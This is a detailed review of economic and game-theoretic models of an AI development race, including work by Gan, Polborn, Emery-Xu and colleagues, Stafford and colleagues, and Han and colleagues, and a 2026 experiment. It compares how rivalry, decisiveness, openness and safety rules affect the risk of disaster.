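| All developers, by a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan states that the inputs are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chooses κ so that three developers put half their computing power into research. The row for three developers is therefore an assumption, and the other rows follow from it.

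The research shares vary widely because *V* rises only slowly as research increases. *V* is 5.0% when developers put 11% of their computing power into research and 8.3% when they put in 50%, so a modest change in the hurdle changes the research share a lot. With four developers, the share reaches its ceiling of 95%, since 5% must go to safety, and adding a fifth developer has no further effect. The length of the takeoff period varies less than the research share. Computing power doubles every six months in the model and research has diminishing returns, so halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival only from 18 to 22.1 months.

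The ordering depends on *V* rising with research, and Gan finds settings where it doesn't. If the takeoff period at full speed is nine months, *V* peaks at a research share of 16% and then falls, because each month at a high capability has become so dangerous that moving through that stage faster reduces total exposure. In that case, no value of κ makes a 50% research share an equilibrium. The same problem arises for any takeoff period shorter than about 13 months.

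### How much of the speed comes from the contest

With three developers, the contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points in the hurdle. But Gan chose κ to fill the gap between the assumed speed and what the other forces could explain, so the figure shows only that if developers really do race that fast while facing that much danger, discounting and the hazard externality cannot fully explain why.

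Gan also calculates how the probability of disaster changes when each force disappears. If winning no longer depends on speed, the hurdle falls to *Nr*, or 0.75%. Developers then put 0.33% of their computing power into research, and the probability of disaster falls from 75% to 12%. A common rule would lower it to 6%, so removing the contest alone achieves 91% of the reduction that a common rule would.

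The contest accounts for a smaller share of the drop in risk if the hazard externality is removed first. Each developer then counts all of the danger that its own research adds but still competes for the prize. The hurdle is *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, or 2.75%, which gives a research share of 3.1% and a risk of 33%. Removing the contest as well lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the total drop. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of its danger gives every private gain from speed, including better odds of the prize, three times as much weight relative to safety. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the drop.

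The result is weaker if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of disaster at full speed:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle | 8.3% a month | 1.7% a month |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the extra risk, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

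At the lower level of danger, the hazard externality is the larger cause on average. Racing still raises the risk from about 4% to 25%, but this is an increase of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

Gan's explanation of a 50% research share fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%. At a risk of 10%, the value of a month at that share is 0.63%, already less than the 0.75% from discounting and the hazard externality, so developers would go faster than that even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median probabilities of 5 to 10%, but argues that the model needs a higher number because it assumes a full-speed takeoff and the surveys do not. A reader who accepts the surveyed figures, however, has much less reason to blame the prize.

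### Requiring more safety without limiting speed

Developers in this model cannot choose their safety effort, so Gan tests the effect of requiring more of it. With three developers, requiring each to devote 10% of its computing power to safety lowers the risk from 75% to 67.5%, and requiring 25% lowers it to 53.6%. The developers also speed up. The share they devote to research rises from 50% to 58.9% under the 10% requirement, and to 75% under the 25% requirement, which is all their remaining computing power.

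Developers speed up because safety research has left less hazard ahead, so each month of delay removes less of it, while the prize and the discount rate are unchanged. More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research produces 25% more knowledge, the risk would be 63% at the original speed, but developers move faster and the risk ends up at 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tries, the extra speed cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

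The requirement still cuts the risk from 75% to 53.6%, a much larger change than any increase from the developers' faster pace. But combining the same 25% safety share with a common rule on speed would cut the risk to 4.1%.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The voluntary accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight but sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In the model, it can therefore lower the risk through safety effort but does not change the hurdle. The race itself would slow if a common rule bound every developer or if developers published all their capability findings at once. Gan does not model how well audits catch dangerous systems, so the calculation covers only part of what the accord might achieve.

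The fixed safety share also seriously limits what Gan's model can show about whether more developers means less safety. Customers' payments do not count towards the developers' payoff, so if developers could choose that share, they would move all the computing power they spend on customers into safety. A real company depends on its customers, so the model cannot show whether another competitor would make it cut its safety team.

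### What one developer's restraint achieves

Both models have something to say about a developer that slows down alone, and they differ on how its rivals respond.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing credibly to a slower and safer approach. Its competitors should then slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. In the small model from earlier, when there are two developers, each puts about 28% of its resources into speed. If one commits to 25%, the other eases back slightly and both are better off. If one commits to 10% instead, the other falls to 24% and the risk of disaster drops from 28% to 20%. But the value of the race then falls from 0.16 to 0.10 for the developer that made the commitment and rises to 0.28 for its rival.

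Gan is less optimistic. If one of three developers slows to the share that a common rule would set, the other two reduce research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%. A common rule at the same share would bring it to 6%, so one developer acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction. Milder restraint does about as well in proportion:

| Research share of the restrained developer | Response of its two rivals | Risk if only one slows | Risk if all three do |
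|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In Gan's model, rivals do not always slow down when one developer does. Its restraint improves their chances of winning, which gives them more to lose from a disaster and so makes them more careful. But it also makes them stronger contenders, so an extra month of speed changes their chances by more. For a small change from a tied race, the first effect is larger only if Π/*B*, the ratio of the prize to the enterprise value, is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of developers. This is always true with two developers. At Gan's ratio of 3, the two effects are equal with three developers. With four, the ratio would have to exceed 8, so rivals would respond to a little restraint by speeding up. Restraint by one developer is therefore less dependable when there are many developers, which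 is also when the race is most dangerous in both models.

In Gan's model, a voluntary promise by all three developers would also fail without enforcement. At the common rule's speed, a month of delay is worth 0.25%, well below each developer's own hurdle of 8.3%, so each would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, the commitment in the other paper has to be credible.

### When more rivals make each developer more careful

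Gan's result on the number of developers depends on how the model divides the hazard among them. In the baseline, four developers at a given speed produce the same total hazard as three, and each accounts for a quarter of it instead of a third. This isolates the effect on incentives, but it also means that a new developer reduces every other developer's share of the hazard without itself adding to the total.

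Gan also tries the alternative, in which each developer carries the same hazard however many others there are. With three developers as the reference point, the condition becomes:

*V* = 3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*) × Π/(Π + *NB*)

The first term no longer grows with *N*, because an extra rival doesn't change how much of the danger it creates a developer takes into account. In the contest term, 1 − 1/*N* rises with the number of developers, because rivals together hold more of the odds of winning, so a developer has more to take from them. The last fraction falls, because each developer's share of the prize shrinks while its enterprise value does not. With Gan's numbers, the contest term peaks at three developers. The whole hurdle is 7.5% with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five.

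So a fourth developer makes each of the others slightly more careful, but it still makes the world less safe because it adds a source of danger. If all four kept research at 50%, the probability of disaster would be 84% instead of 75%, and their slightly slower pace offsets only part of that increase. Gan finds that the total risk rises with each addition from one developer to five, but presents this as a numerical result for these settings, not a general law.

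One of the authors of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* had reached a more surprising conclusion the year before. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors are the worst case and that further ones make everybody more careful. In that model each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, *x*. There is a threshold that nobody knows in advance, and if the loosest developer crosses it, everyone gets −1. Otherwise each developer wins a prize π with a probability equal to *x*^α divided by the sum of all the developers' *x*^α, where α measures decisiveness. (Polborn's π is the value of the prize itself, not a share as in Gan.)

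If the risk of disaster rises in proportion to *x*, the risk in the safest equilibrium is:

risk = 1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + π/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)απ)]

With π = 0.1 and α = 3, this is 6.7% for two developers, 6.1% for three, 4.5% for five and 2.6% for ten. A developer that loosens its restrictions more than its rivals do puts itself in the same danger whether it has one rival or nine, but a small advantage adds less to its chance of winning when there are more rivals. The result holds whenever the prize is worth no more to a developer than avoiding a disaster.

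Polborn's result needs two qualifications. Everyone being completely reckless is always another equilibrium, because a developer that holds back alone falls behind without making anyone safer. All developers also share one threshold, so a tenth developer that is as careful as the other nine adds no danger. If each system could fail in its own way, total risk could rise with the number of developers, as in Gan's alternative case, even while each developer became more careful.

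The models differ mainly in how much a developer is affected by the danger it creates when it has many competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, a developer's carelessness matters only if it wins, which is unlikely when the field is large. In Gan's baseline, each developer's share of the total danger shrinks as others join. In Polborn's model, any developer at the front can bring disaster on everyone, itself included, however many rivals it has. Polborn also assumes that every developer brings a product to market and that they then compete. This is closer to an industry in which several companies sell similar systems than to a race that ends with the first success.

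## The case that the effect depends on how much a small lead decides

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the competitor with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online 2023, print 2024) use the same model for two states, except that luck also affects who wins. They conclude that decisiveness, or how much a small lead determines the winner, affects both how dangerous a close rival is and whether rivals should see each other's progress.

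### From luck to certainty

A developer's score is still its capability minus its safety level. The contest success function is:

chance that *i* wins = exp(*m* × score of *i*) / [exp(*m* × score of *i*) + exp(*m* × score of *j*)]

Here exp(*z*) means 2.718 raised to the power *z*, and *m* is decisiveness, which is at least 0. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the leader's chance of winning is 1/[1 + exp(−*m* × lead)]. The table shows how this chance is affected by a lead of 0.1, a tenth of what a developer adds to its score by abandoning every precaution.

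| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 50 | 99% |

As *m* grows without limit, even the smallest lead becomes certain to win, and both developers' safety levels and payoffs approach those in the older model, which is therefore an extreme case of this one. Roussel and colleagues use the same kind of contest, but their parameter σ measures technological uncertainty, so the smallest lead becomes certain to win as σ approaches 0.

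Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when developers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one.

### Two developers that know they are level

Suppose two developers know that they are equally capable, and both choose safety level *s*. One of them cuts its level by a small amount ε. At even odds, this raises its chance of winning by *m*ε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the gain is *m*ε*es*/4. The cost is ε/2, because the developer wins half the time and its system is then less safe. In equilibrium the two are equal:

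*s* = 2/(*me*), or 1 if that is larger than 1

In the older model, two evenly matched developers take no precautions whenever enmity is above 0. In this model, with enmity of 0.9, they choose a precaution level of 0.22 at *m* = 10 and 0.44 at *m* = 5. Below *m* = 2.2, they take every precaution. At *m* = 2.2, a developer that abandoned all precautions against a fully careful rival would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 90%, but would then be certain to cause a disaster.

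The next table gives the risk of disaster at different capability gaps when both developers know the gap and enmity is 0.9. The values come from solving the model's equations.

| Capability gap | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 | Highest score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 53% | 44% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |

As in the original result, close rivals are the most dangerous pair in every column. But the gap matters less when luck has more influence on who wins. Disaster is no longer certain in a tie. Even a large lead leaves some risk, because the laggard is less careful and sometimes wins. At a gap of 1 and *m* = 5, the leader takes every precaution, but the laggard chooses a safety level of only 0.34 and wins about 16% of the time.

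Luck also makes low enmity more protective. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary enmity with capabilities public and the maximum capability μ set at 0.72. Their equations give approximately these risks:

| Enmity | *m* = 5 | Highest score always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | under 1% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 53% |
| 1 | 56% | 76% |

Mild rivalry is almost harmless in the middle column but already quite dangerous in the right-hand column. If a tiny lead is enough to win the prize, a developer that only slightly prefers its own victory to a rival's still has a reason to undercut the rival on safety.

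In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use this to explain why leading AI laboratories regularly publish their capabilities and still invest significantly in safety, which the older model does not predict. They suggest that even moderate uncertainty about the path of development makes a race to the bottom not worth the risk. This is a possible explanation, but low enmity or pressure from customers or regulators would produce the same behavior. Moderate uncertainty is also not enough by itself if enmity is high, since evenly matched developers at *m* = 5 still give up more than half of their precautions.

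### What rivals do when they see each other

Revealing capabilities leads rivals to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. When the gap is large, the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful without much risk of being overtaken.

The limiting case where the highest score always wins shows both effects. Let μ be 1.44 and enmity 0.9. A developer with a capability of 0.72, the middle of the range, chooses a safety level of 0.38 if it cannot see its rival's capability. If it learns that it is 0.5 ahead, it chooses 0.56. If it learns that the two are level, it chooses zero. Whether openness helps on average depends on how often developers make each discovery and how much they change their safety levels in response.

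Emery-Xu and colleagues use these values of μ and enmity for their main comparison. The risks below are approximate and come from their formulas.

| What developers know | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 | Highest score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 11% | 20% |
| Own capability | 40% | 47% | 49% |
| Both capabilities | 39% | 52% | 49% |

Risk generally rises with decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for the first two rows wherever there is any risk. For public capabilities, they prove only that risk is higher at the most decisive extreme than at the least decisive one, and in their simulations it falls slightly once *m* is above 20. As in the older model, risk is never higher when competitors know nobody's capability than when each knows only its own.

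They emphasize the reversal between the last two rows, with public information riskier than private information above *m* = 6 and safer below it. They attribute this to how close the scores are. When developers can see each other's capabilities, the leader gives up safety until the two scores are nearly level, where luck matters most. A fall in decisiveness therefore quickly removes the reason to cut safety. When capabilities are private, scores are usually further apart, so the same fall changes each developer's chances less and safety recovers slowly. They conclude that public information is riskier only when decisiveness is high. This would explain why Armstrong and colleagues, who assumed the most decisive race possible, so often found that openness was harmful.

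However, the formula behind the figures for private information adds luck to each developer's capability, whereas the contest adds luck to each developer's score. The two agree only when luck plays no part. Stronger developers give up some of their advantage for safety, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do. Luck therefore affects the outcome more than the formula implies, and cutting safety raises a developer's chance of winning by less.

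In a direct numerical solution of the game as stated, with *m* = 5, the developer in the middle of the range chooses a safety level of about 0.59, compared with 0.48 under the formula. The risk under private information is then about 32%, not the formula's 40%, and so falls below the 39% under public information. At *m* = 3, the risks are about 13% with private information and 18% with public. At these settings, secrecy therefore seems to remain safer in less decisive races too, and the switch at *m* = 6 appears to come from the formula.

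The figures for public information do not depend on that formula. The risk is still 18% at *m* = 3 and 52% at *m* = 10, so visible rivals are much less dangerous when a small lead has little effect on who wins. But the broader claim, that openness becomes the safer policy whenever decisiveness falls far enough, needs a corrected calculation before anyone relies on it.

### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the American missile programme of the late 1950s as their example of a laggard that cannot see its rival's position. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. They argue that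 there might have been no dangerous race if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed its real position.

Fear of being behind fits the first few years of the American missile build-up well, but it cannot explain most of it. The United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead. By 1965 it had built more than 1,000 missiles, most of them after it learned this.

South Africa is cited as an example of a hidden programme that set off no race. It worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Its rivals did not know how far it had progressed, so they saw no lead to respond to.

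The atomic bomb is their main example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well when a bomb would be ready. Spending rose until the Manhattan Project had cost 0.4% of American GDP, and the project went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. (Their calculations had shown that this was improbable.)

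The timing fits the model, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which made a German victory worse for it. Enmity and decisiveness rose together, so their effects can't be separated in this case. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose. Little of the race remained by then, so it can hardly explain those risks.

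In the model, developers' safety choices depend on how decisive they believe a small lead to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn against hype. Claims that progress will be rapid and certain can persuade developers that a small lead will settle the race, and they may then cut safety for an advantage that turns out to be worth little.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a laggard may run risky tests before the race ends. They represent this with a weight γ on the winner's safety:

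overall safety = γ × winner's safety level + (1 − γ) × loser's safety level

At γ = 1 only the winner matters, as before. At γ = 0.5, the lowest value they allow, both matter equally.

In the earlier case with a known gap of 0.5, *m* = 10 and enmity of 0.9, the leader's safety level is 0.53, the laggard's is 0.18, and the risk of disaster is 53%. If γ falls to 0.5 and neither developer changes its safety level, the risk rises to 64%. The rise is a selection effect. The loser is usually the less capable developer, which cut safety more in the hope of winning, and its low safety now adds to the risk even when it loses.

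Each developer's precautions now partly protect a rival whose success it hardly values. In response, the leader's precautions drop to 0.41 and the laggard takes none, which raises the risk to 80%. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this free-riding a public-good effect. They compare it with air pollution, where governments have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides because more of the benefit of cutting sulphur stays in the country that cuts it.

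Free-riding has a simple formula when nobody knows any capability. Each developer's safety level, before the cap at 1, is multiplied by:

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*)

The first term is the protection a developer gives itself when it wins, and the second is the protection it gives its rival, discounted by enmity. With γ = 0.5 and enmity of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.55. At μ = 1.44, the risk rises from 1% to 46% when *m* is 5, and from 11% to 51% when *m* is 10. Both developers choose the same safety level in this version, so no selection effect occurs and free-riding accounts for the whole increase.

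With private information and enmity below 1, weak developers become more careful as γ falls, because their safety now matters even when they lose. The most dangerous developers are then the moderately strong ones, which are also more likely to win. In all three versions, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises as the loser's safety matters more. In their forum summary, they conclude that if losers can cause disasters, governments should pay more attention to the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader, because free-riding does the most harm there.

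The formula probably understates the danger, however, because it averages the two safety levels. If both developers choose a safety level of 0.8, the average gives a 20% risk of disaster, but if both run their systems and each can fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 36%.

### More than two developers, and more than one move

Emery-Xu and colleagues model only two developers, so they do not test whether more competitors reduce safety. Their contest extends easily to more, though. If *n* developers know that they are all level, the same reasoning as before gives:

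*s* = *n*/[(*n* − 1)*me*], or 1 if that is larger than 1

With *m* = 5 and enmity of 0.9, each developer's safety level is 0.44 with two developers, 0.33 with three and 0.25 with ten. Adding developers reduces safety, but most of the fall comes with the first few added, and the level never drops below 0.22, half of what it is with two developers.

Luck also undermines the older result that only the nearest rival matters. Suppose enmity is 1, *m* is 5 and the leader is 0.5 ahead of every follower. If the highest score always wins, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 whether it has one follower or five. If luck also affects who wins, the leader chooses 0.64 against one follower and 0.40 against five, and the risk of disaster rises from 47% to 69%. Each follower has some chance of winning, and five of them together win half the time. Additional followers can therefore reduce the leader's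 safety without narrowing its lead, provided each has a real chance of winning.

Developers in this model also choose only once, with fixed budgets and no way to leave the race. They cannot decide what to reveal, spy on one another or make an agreement that depends on what they see. The lack of such agreements matters for openness, because Gan reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms adjust over time, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

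Decisiveness is also fixed, and both developers know its value. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest letting it change during the race, as they believe it did for the atomic bomb, or letting developers hold different beliefs about it. A developer that thinks a small lead decides little might still cut safety if it believes its rival thinks otherwise.

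## The case that falling behind is what makes developers unsafe

In the models by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., the laggard takes fewer precautions than the leader, but a wide gap still makes the race safer because the laggard seldom wins. Other researchers think the laggard is the main danger, because a developer that is losing but still has a chance has a strong reason to cut corners. In their view, the race might become safer if the laggard caught up.

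### A technology that becomes safer with waiting

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that race to deploy a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Their paper is a draft that they mark as preliminary. In the earlier models a developer chooses its safety level once, but here it can also be careful by waiting until it understands the technology better. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, which its rival can see:

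- At level 1, it can deploy a basic version of the technology, which it barely understands.
- At level 2, it understands the basic version well and can also deploy an advanced version, which it barely understands.
- At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can win with no risk of disaster.

In each period, both states simultaneously choose whether to wait or deploy a version. A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. If both deploy, the more advanced version takes effect first, and equally advanced versions have an even chance of going first. If neither state has won or caused a disaster, each has a fixed chance of moving up a level before the next period. Relative to winning, losing lowers a state's payoff by *e* and a disaster lowers it by 1, so *e* again measures enmity.

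Let δ₀ be the risk of disaster from a version the state barely understands, and δ₁ the smaller risk from one it understands well. Let *p* be the chance that deploying the basic version ends the race, whether by success or disaster.

### When the laggard waits and when it gambles

Suppose both states are at level 2. If both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects a loss of *e*/2. A state that deploys the basic version instead has a chance *p* of ending the race immediately, which removes that expected loss, but it also causes a disaster with probability δ₁. Deploying is better than waiting if *pe*/2 is greater than δ₁, which is the same as:

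*ep* > 2δ₁

Now suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and the leader deploys the basic version in every period. Each attempt gives the leader a chance of *p* − δ₁ of winning. If the laggard deploys its own basic version as well, it goes first half the time, so in effect it takes over half of the leader's attempts. Each attempt it takes over adds δ₀ − δ₁ to the risk of disaster, because the laggard understands the technology less well. It also removes a *p* − δ₁ chance of losing, which would cost the laggard *e*. When knowledge grows slowly enough to ignore, the laggard gambles if:

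*e*(*p* − δ₁) > δ₀ − δ₁

Otherwise the laggard waits until it catches up. Stafford and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where well-understood versions are nearly safe and barely understood ones are moderately risky. When *ep* is low, nobody takes any risk. When *ep* is higher, states at the same level deploy but a laggard waits, so the race is riskier if the laggard catches up. When *ep* is higher still, the laggard gambles, and the race is riskier while the laggard remains behind. Enmity and the effectiveness of the basic version can partly substitute for each other, but the laggard gambles only if both are above a minimum.

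For example, suppose the basic version ends the race half the time and carries a disaster risk of 25% for a state that barely understands it and 2% for one that understands it well. The laggard then gambles if enmity is above about 0.48. If the basic version ends the race only 30% of the time, the laggard gambles only if enmity is above about 0.82.

The table shows the solution of the full model for this example. It assumes that the advanced version ends the race 80% of the time, including a 25% chance of disaster, and that each state has a 5% chance per period of moving up a level. Where the model has several equilibria, the table uses the safest, as Stafford and colleagues do.

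| Enmity | What the laggard does | What the leader does | Risk of disaster with a laggard | Risk if both are at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Waits | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | Waits | Deploys the basic version | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 0.6 | Gambles | Deploys the advanced version | 33.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.9 | Gambles | Deploys the advanced version | 33.1% | 31.1% |

At an enmity of 0.6, the laggard's gamble also changes what the leader does. The leader could still use the basic version at a 2% risk, but it switches to the advanced version, at a 25% risk, to finish before the laggard either wins or causes a disaster. This switch raises the overall risk from about 26% to 33%. Because the advanced version takes effect first, the leader's response to the laggard causes about five in six of the disasters.

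At an enmity of 0.9, shown in the last row, being level no longer protects the states, because level rivals also rush to deploy the advanced version. They may also rush at 0.3 and 0.6. Both cases have a second equilibrium, with a 31% risk, in which each state rushes because it expects the other to. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that real rivals may fail to coordinate on the safest equilibrium. Their claim that a close race can be safer therefore depends partly on rivals expecting restraint from each other.

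### Making the technology safer can increase the risk

In the same model, safety research that makes a technology less risky can make disaster more likely, because states stop waiting to understand the technology before deploying it. Stafford and colleagues vary the risk of the barely understood versions, starting with one state ahead and enmity of 0.3. If that risk is below about 17% per attempt, both states deploy the strongest version they can. Above about 20%, both wait, and they use only the basic version if the laggard catches up. Solving the model at their settings gives an overall risk of disaster of about 4% when the risk per attempt is 22%, and about 17% when it is 16%.

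Below that point, further improvements reduce the overall risk. At higher enmity, states already take more risks, so safety research is less likely to backfire. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results would make the strongest version much safer, or focus on making weaker versions safe so that states choose those instead.

Stafford and colleagues also extend the model to three states. One leader with two laggards is the safest arrangement when enmity is low or the basic version is ineffective. Three evenly matched states are safest when enmity and effectiveness are both high, and two leaders with one laggard can be safest in between. Because all these arrangements have three states, the results do not show what happens when another state joins. Stafford and colleagues suspect that more competitors would raise the risk,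 because each would have less hope of reaching the safe version first.

### A race in which unsafe play spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race over many rounds in which developers can copy one another. In each round, a developer plays either SAFE, which costs *c* and moves it forward one step, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward *s* > 1 steps. The developers share a benefit *b* in every round, in proportion to their speed. The first to complete *W* steps wins a much larger prize *B*, which developers split if they tie.

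Unsafe play carries two risks. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability *p*ᵣ of suffering a setback and losing everything it has earned. This probability is proportionally lower if it plays UNSAFE only some of the time. Somebody may also discover its unsafe play in any round, and the developer then loses that round's benefit.

Han and colleagues consider three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which starts with SAFE and then copies the rival's last move. In a simulated population of 100 developers, those with lower payoffs tend to copy those with higher payoffs. A strategy can therefore spread even if everyone would be better off using a different one.

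In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefit from each round. Payoffs are averages per round, so if everyone is unsafe, they earn *s* times as much per round by finishing sooner, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*ᵣ. Universal safety is better for the developers if 1 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ), or:

*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*

Safe play needs a higher risk than this to spread. Against an unsafe rival, a safe developer earns almost nothing, while the unsafe one takes the whole prize. Han and colleagues compare how each strategy does on average against both, and find that safe play spreads only if:

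*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are setback risks of 33% and 78%. Between them, developers become unsafe even though they would all prefer that everyone be safe, so enforcing safety helps. Above 78%, safe play spreads without enforcement. Below 33%, enforcement reduces the developers' average payoff. With a 10% setback risk, for instance, developers earn 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times as much when all are unsafe as when all are safe, so a rule that made everyone safe would cut payoffs by about 26%.

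Welfare in that last result is the developers' average payoff and excludes everyone else. Han and colleagues also try a version in which a setback destroys a safe rival's earnings, but the short-race thresholds do not change because the safe rival has almost no earnings to lose. The calculation therefore gives no reason to tolerate a small risk of a disaster that would kill people outside the race.

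More developers make unsafe play spread more easily. With *N* developers, the threshold for safe play to spread becomes:

*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(*NH*ₙ*s*), where *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*

| Number of developers | Setback risk needed for safe play to spread (*s* = 1.5) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 98% |

The risk above which developers are better off if they all play safe stays at 33% throughout, so the range in which enforcement would help grows. A larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that is always unsafe, and one is enough to take the prize from everyone who plays safe.

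### Long races and the threat of copying

In a long race, the final prize is so distant that the benefit from each round matters more. Han and colleagues illustrate this with *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. If nobody ever finds out about unsafe play, the payoffs per round before any setback are:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| UNSAFE | 2.4 | 2.0 |

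Developers then earn 2 per round if they all play unsafe and 1 if they all play safe, so they do better all playing unsafe unless the setback risk is above 50%. Conditionally safe developers can prevail over always-unsafe ones at any risk above 25%, because they earn 1 per round with each other and lose very little to an unsafe rival before copying it. Always-safe developers keep losing to unsafe rivals, so they can prevail only if the risk is above 64%.

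When the setback risk is between 25% and 50%, safety can therefore spread even though it lowers developers' payoffs. At a risk of 30%, developers would earn an average of 1.4 per round if they all played unsafe, compared with 1 if they all played safe. Han and colleagues would encourage more risk-taking in such cases. Monitoring also has a large effect. If others detect unsafe play half the time, always-safe developers prevail over always-unsafe ones even with no setback risk, but universal safety is better for developers only when that risk is above 33%.

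Each developer in this game reacts only to its rival's last move, not to the capability gap, so the game can show how unsafe play spreads but not whether falling behind causes it.

### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested both influences by having people play a version of the game. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company, with the payoffs in the table above. Choosing SAFE moved a company forward one step, and choosing UNSAFE moved it one and a half steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it.

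The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two shared them if they tied. A winner that had chosen UNSAFE could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. The loser faced no setback, however often it had chosen UNSAFE. For example, if a race lasted nine rounds and one company chose UNSAFE in all nine while the other chose it in eight, the first would win and have about 118 units, or nothing if it suffered a setback, and the second would have about 17. That gap corresponds to enmity of about 0.86.

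Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers then added the 10% treatment, where the test statistics and regressions point to somewhat more unsafe play, although a figure caption states the opposite.

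The results on rivals and race position come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. It links each choice from the second round onwards to the previous round:

- **The rival's last move.** If a participant had just played SAFE in a race with an average gap, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of UNSAFE by about 1.8. That would raise an even chance to about 65%.
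- **Race position.** If both had just played SAFE, each step behind multiplied the odds of UNSAFE by about 1.3, which would raise an even chance to about 57%. It takes two rounds in which only the rival is unsafe to fall one step behind.

The evidence for the effect of race position is weak. The effect's p-value is 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out the participant's first move. The effect's direction also depends on the participant's previous choice. Adding up the coefficients shows that after an unsafe choice, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. The simpler regressions, which average over these cases, show no sign that laggards were less safe.

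The evidence for an effect of the rival's last move is stronger, but not in every analysis. In the registered type of regression, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the effect on a participant who had just played SAFE is less than half as large, with a p-value of 0.057. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so these associations may not be causal. The title's claim about falling behind goes further than the data allow. The results fit better with people copying unsafe rivals than with people cutting safety because they are losing.

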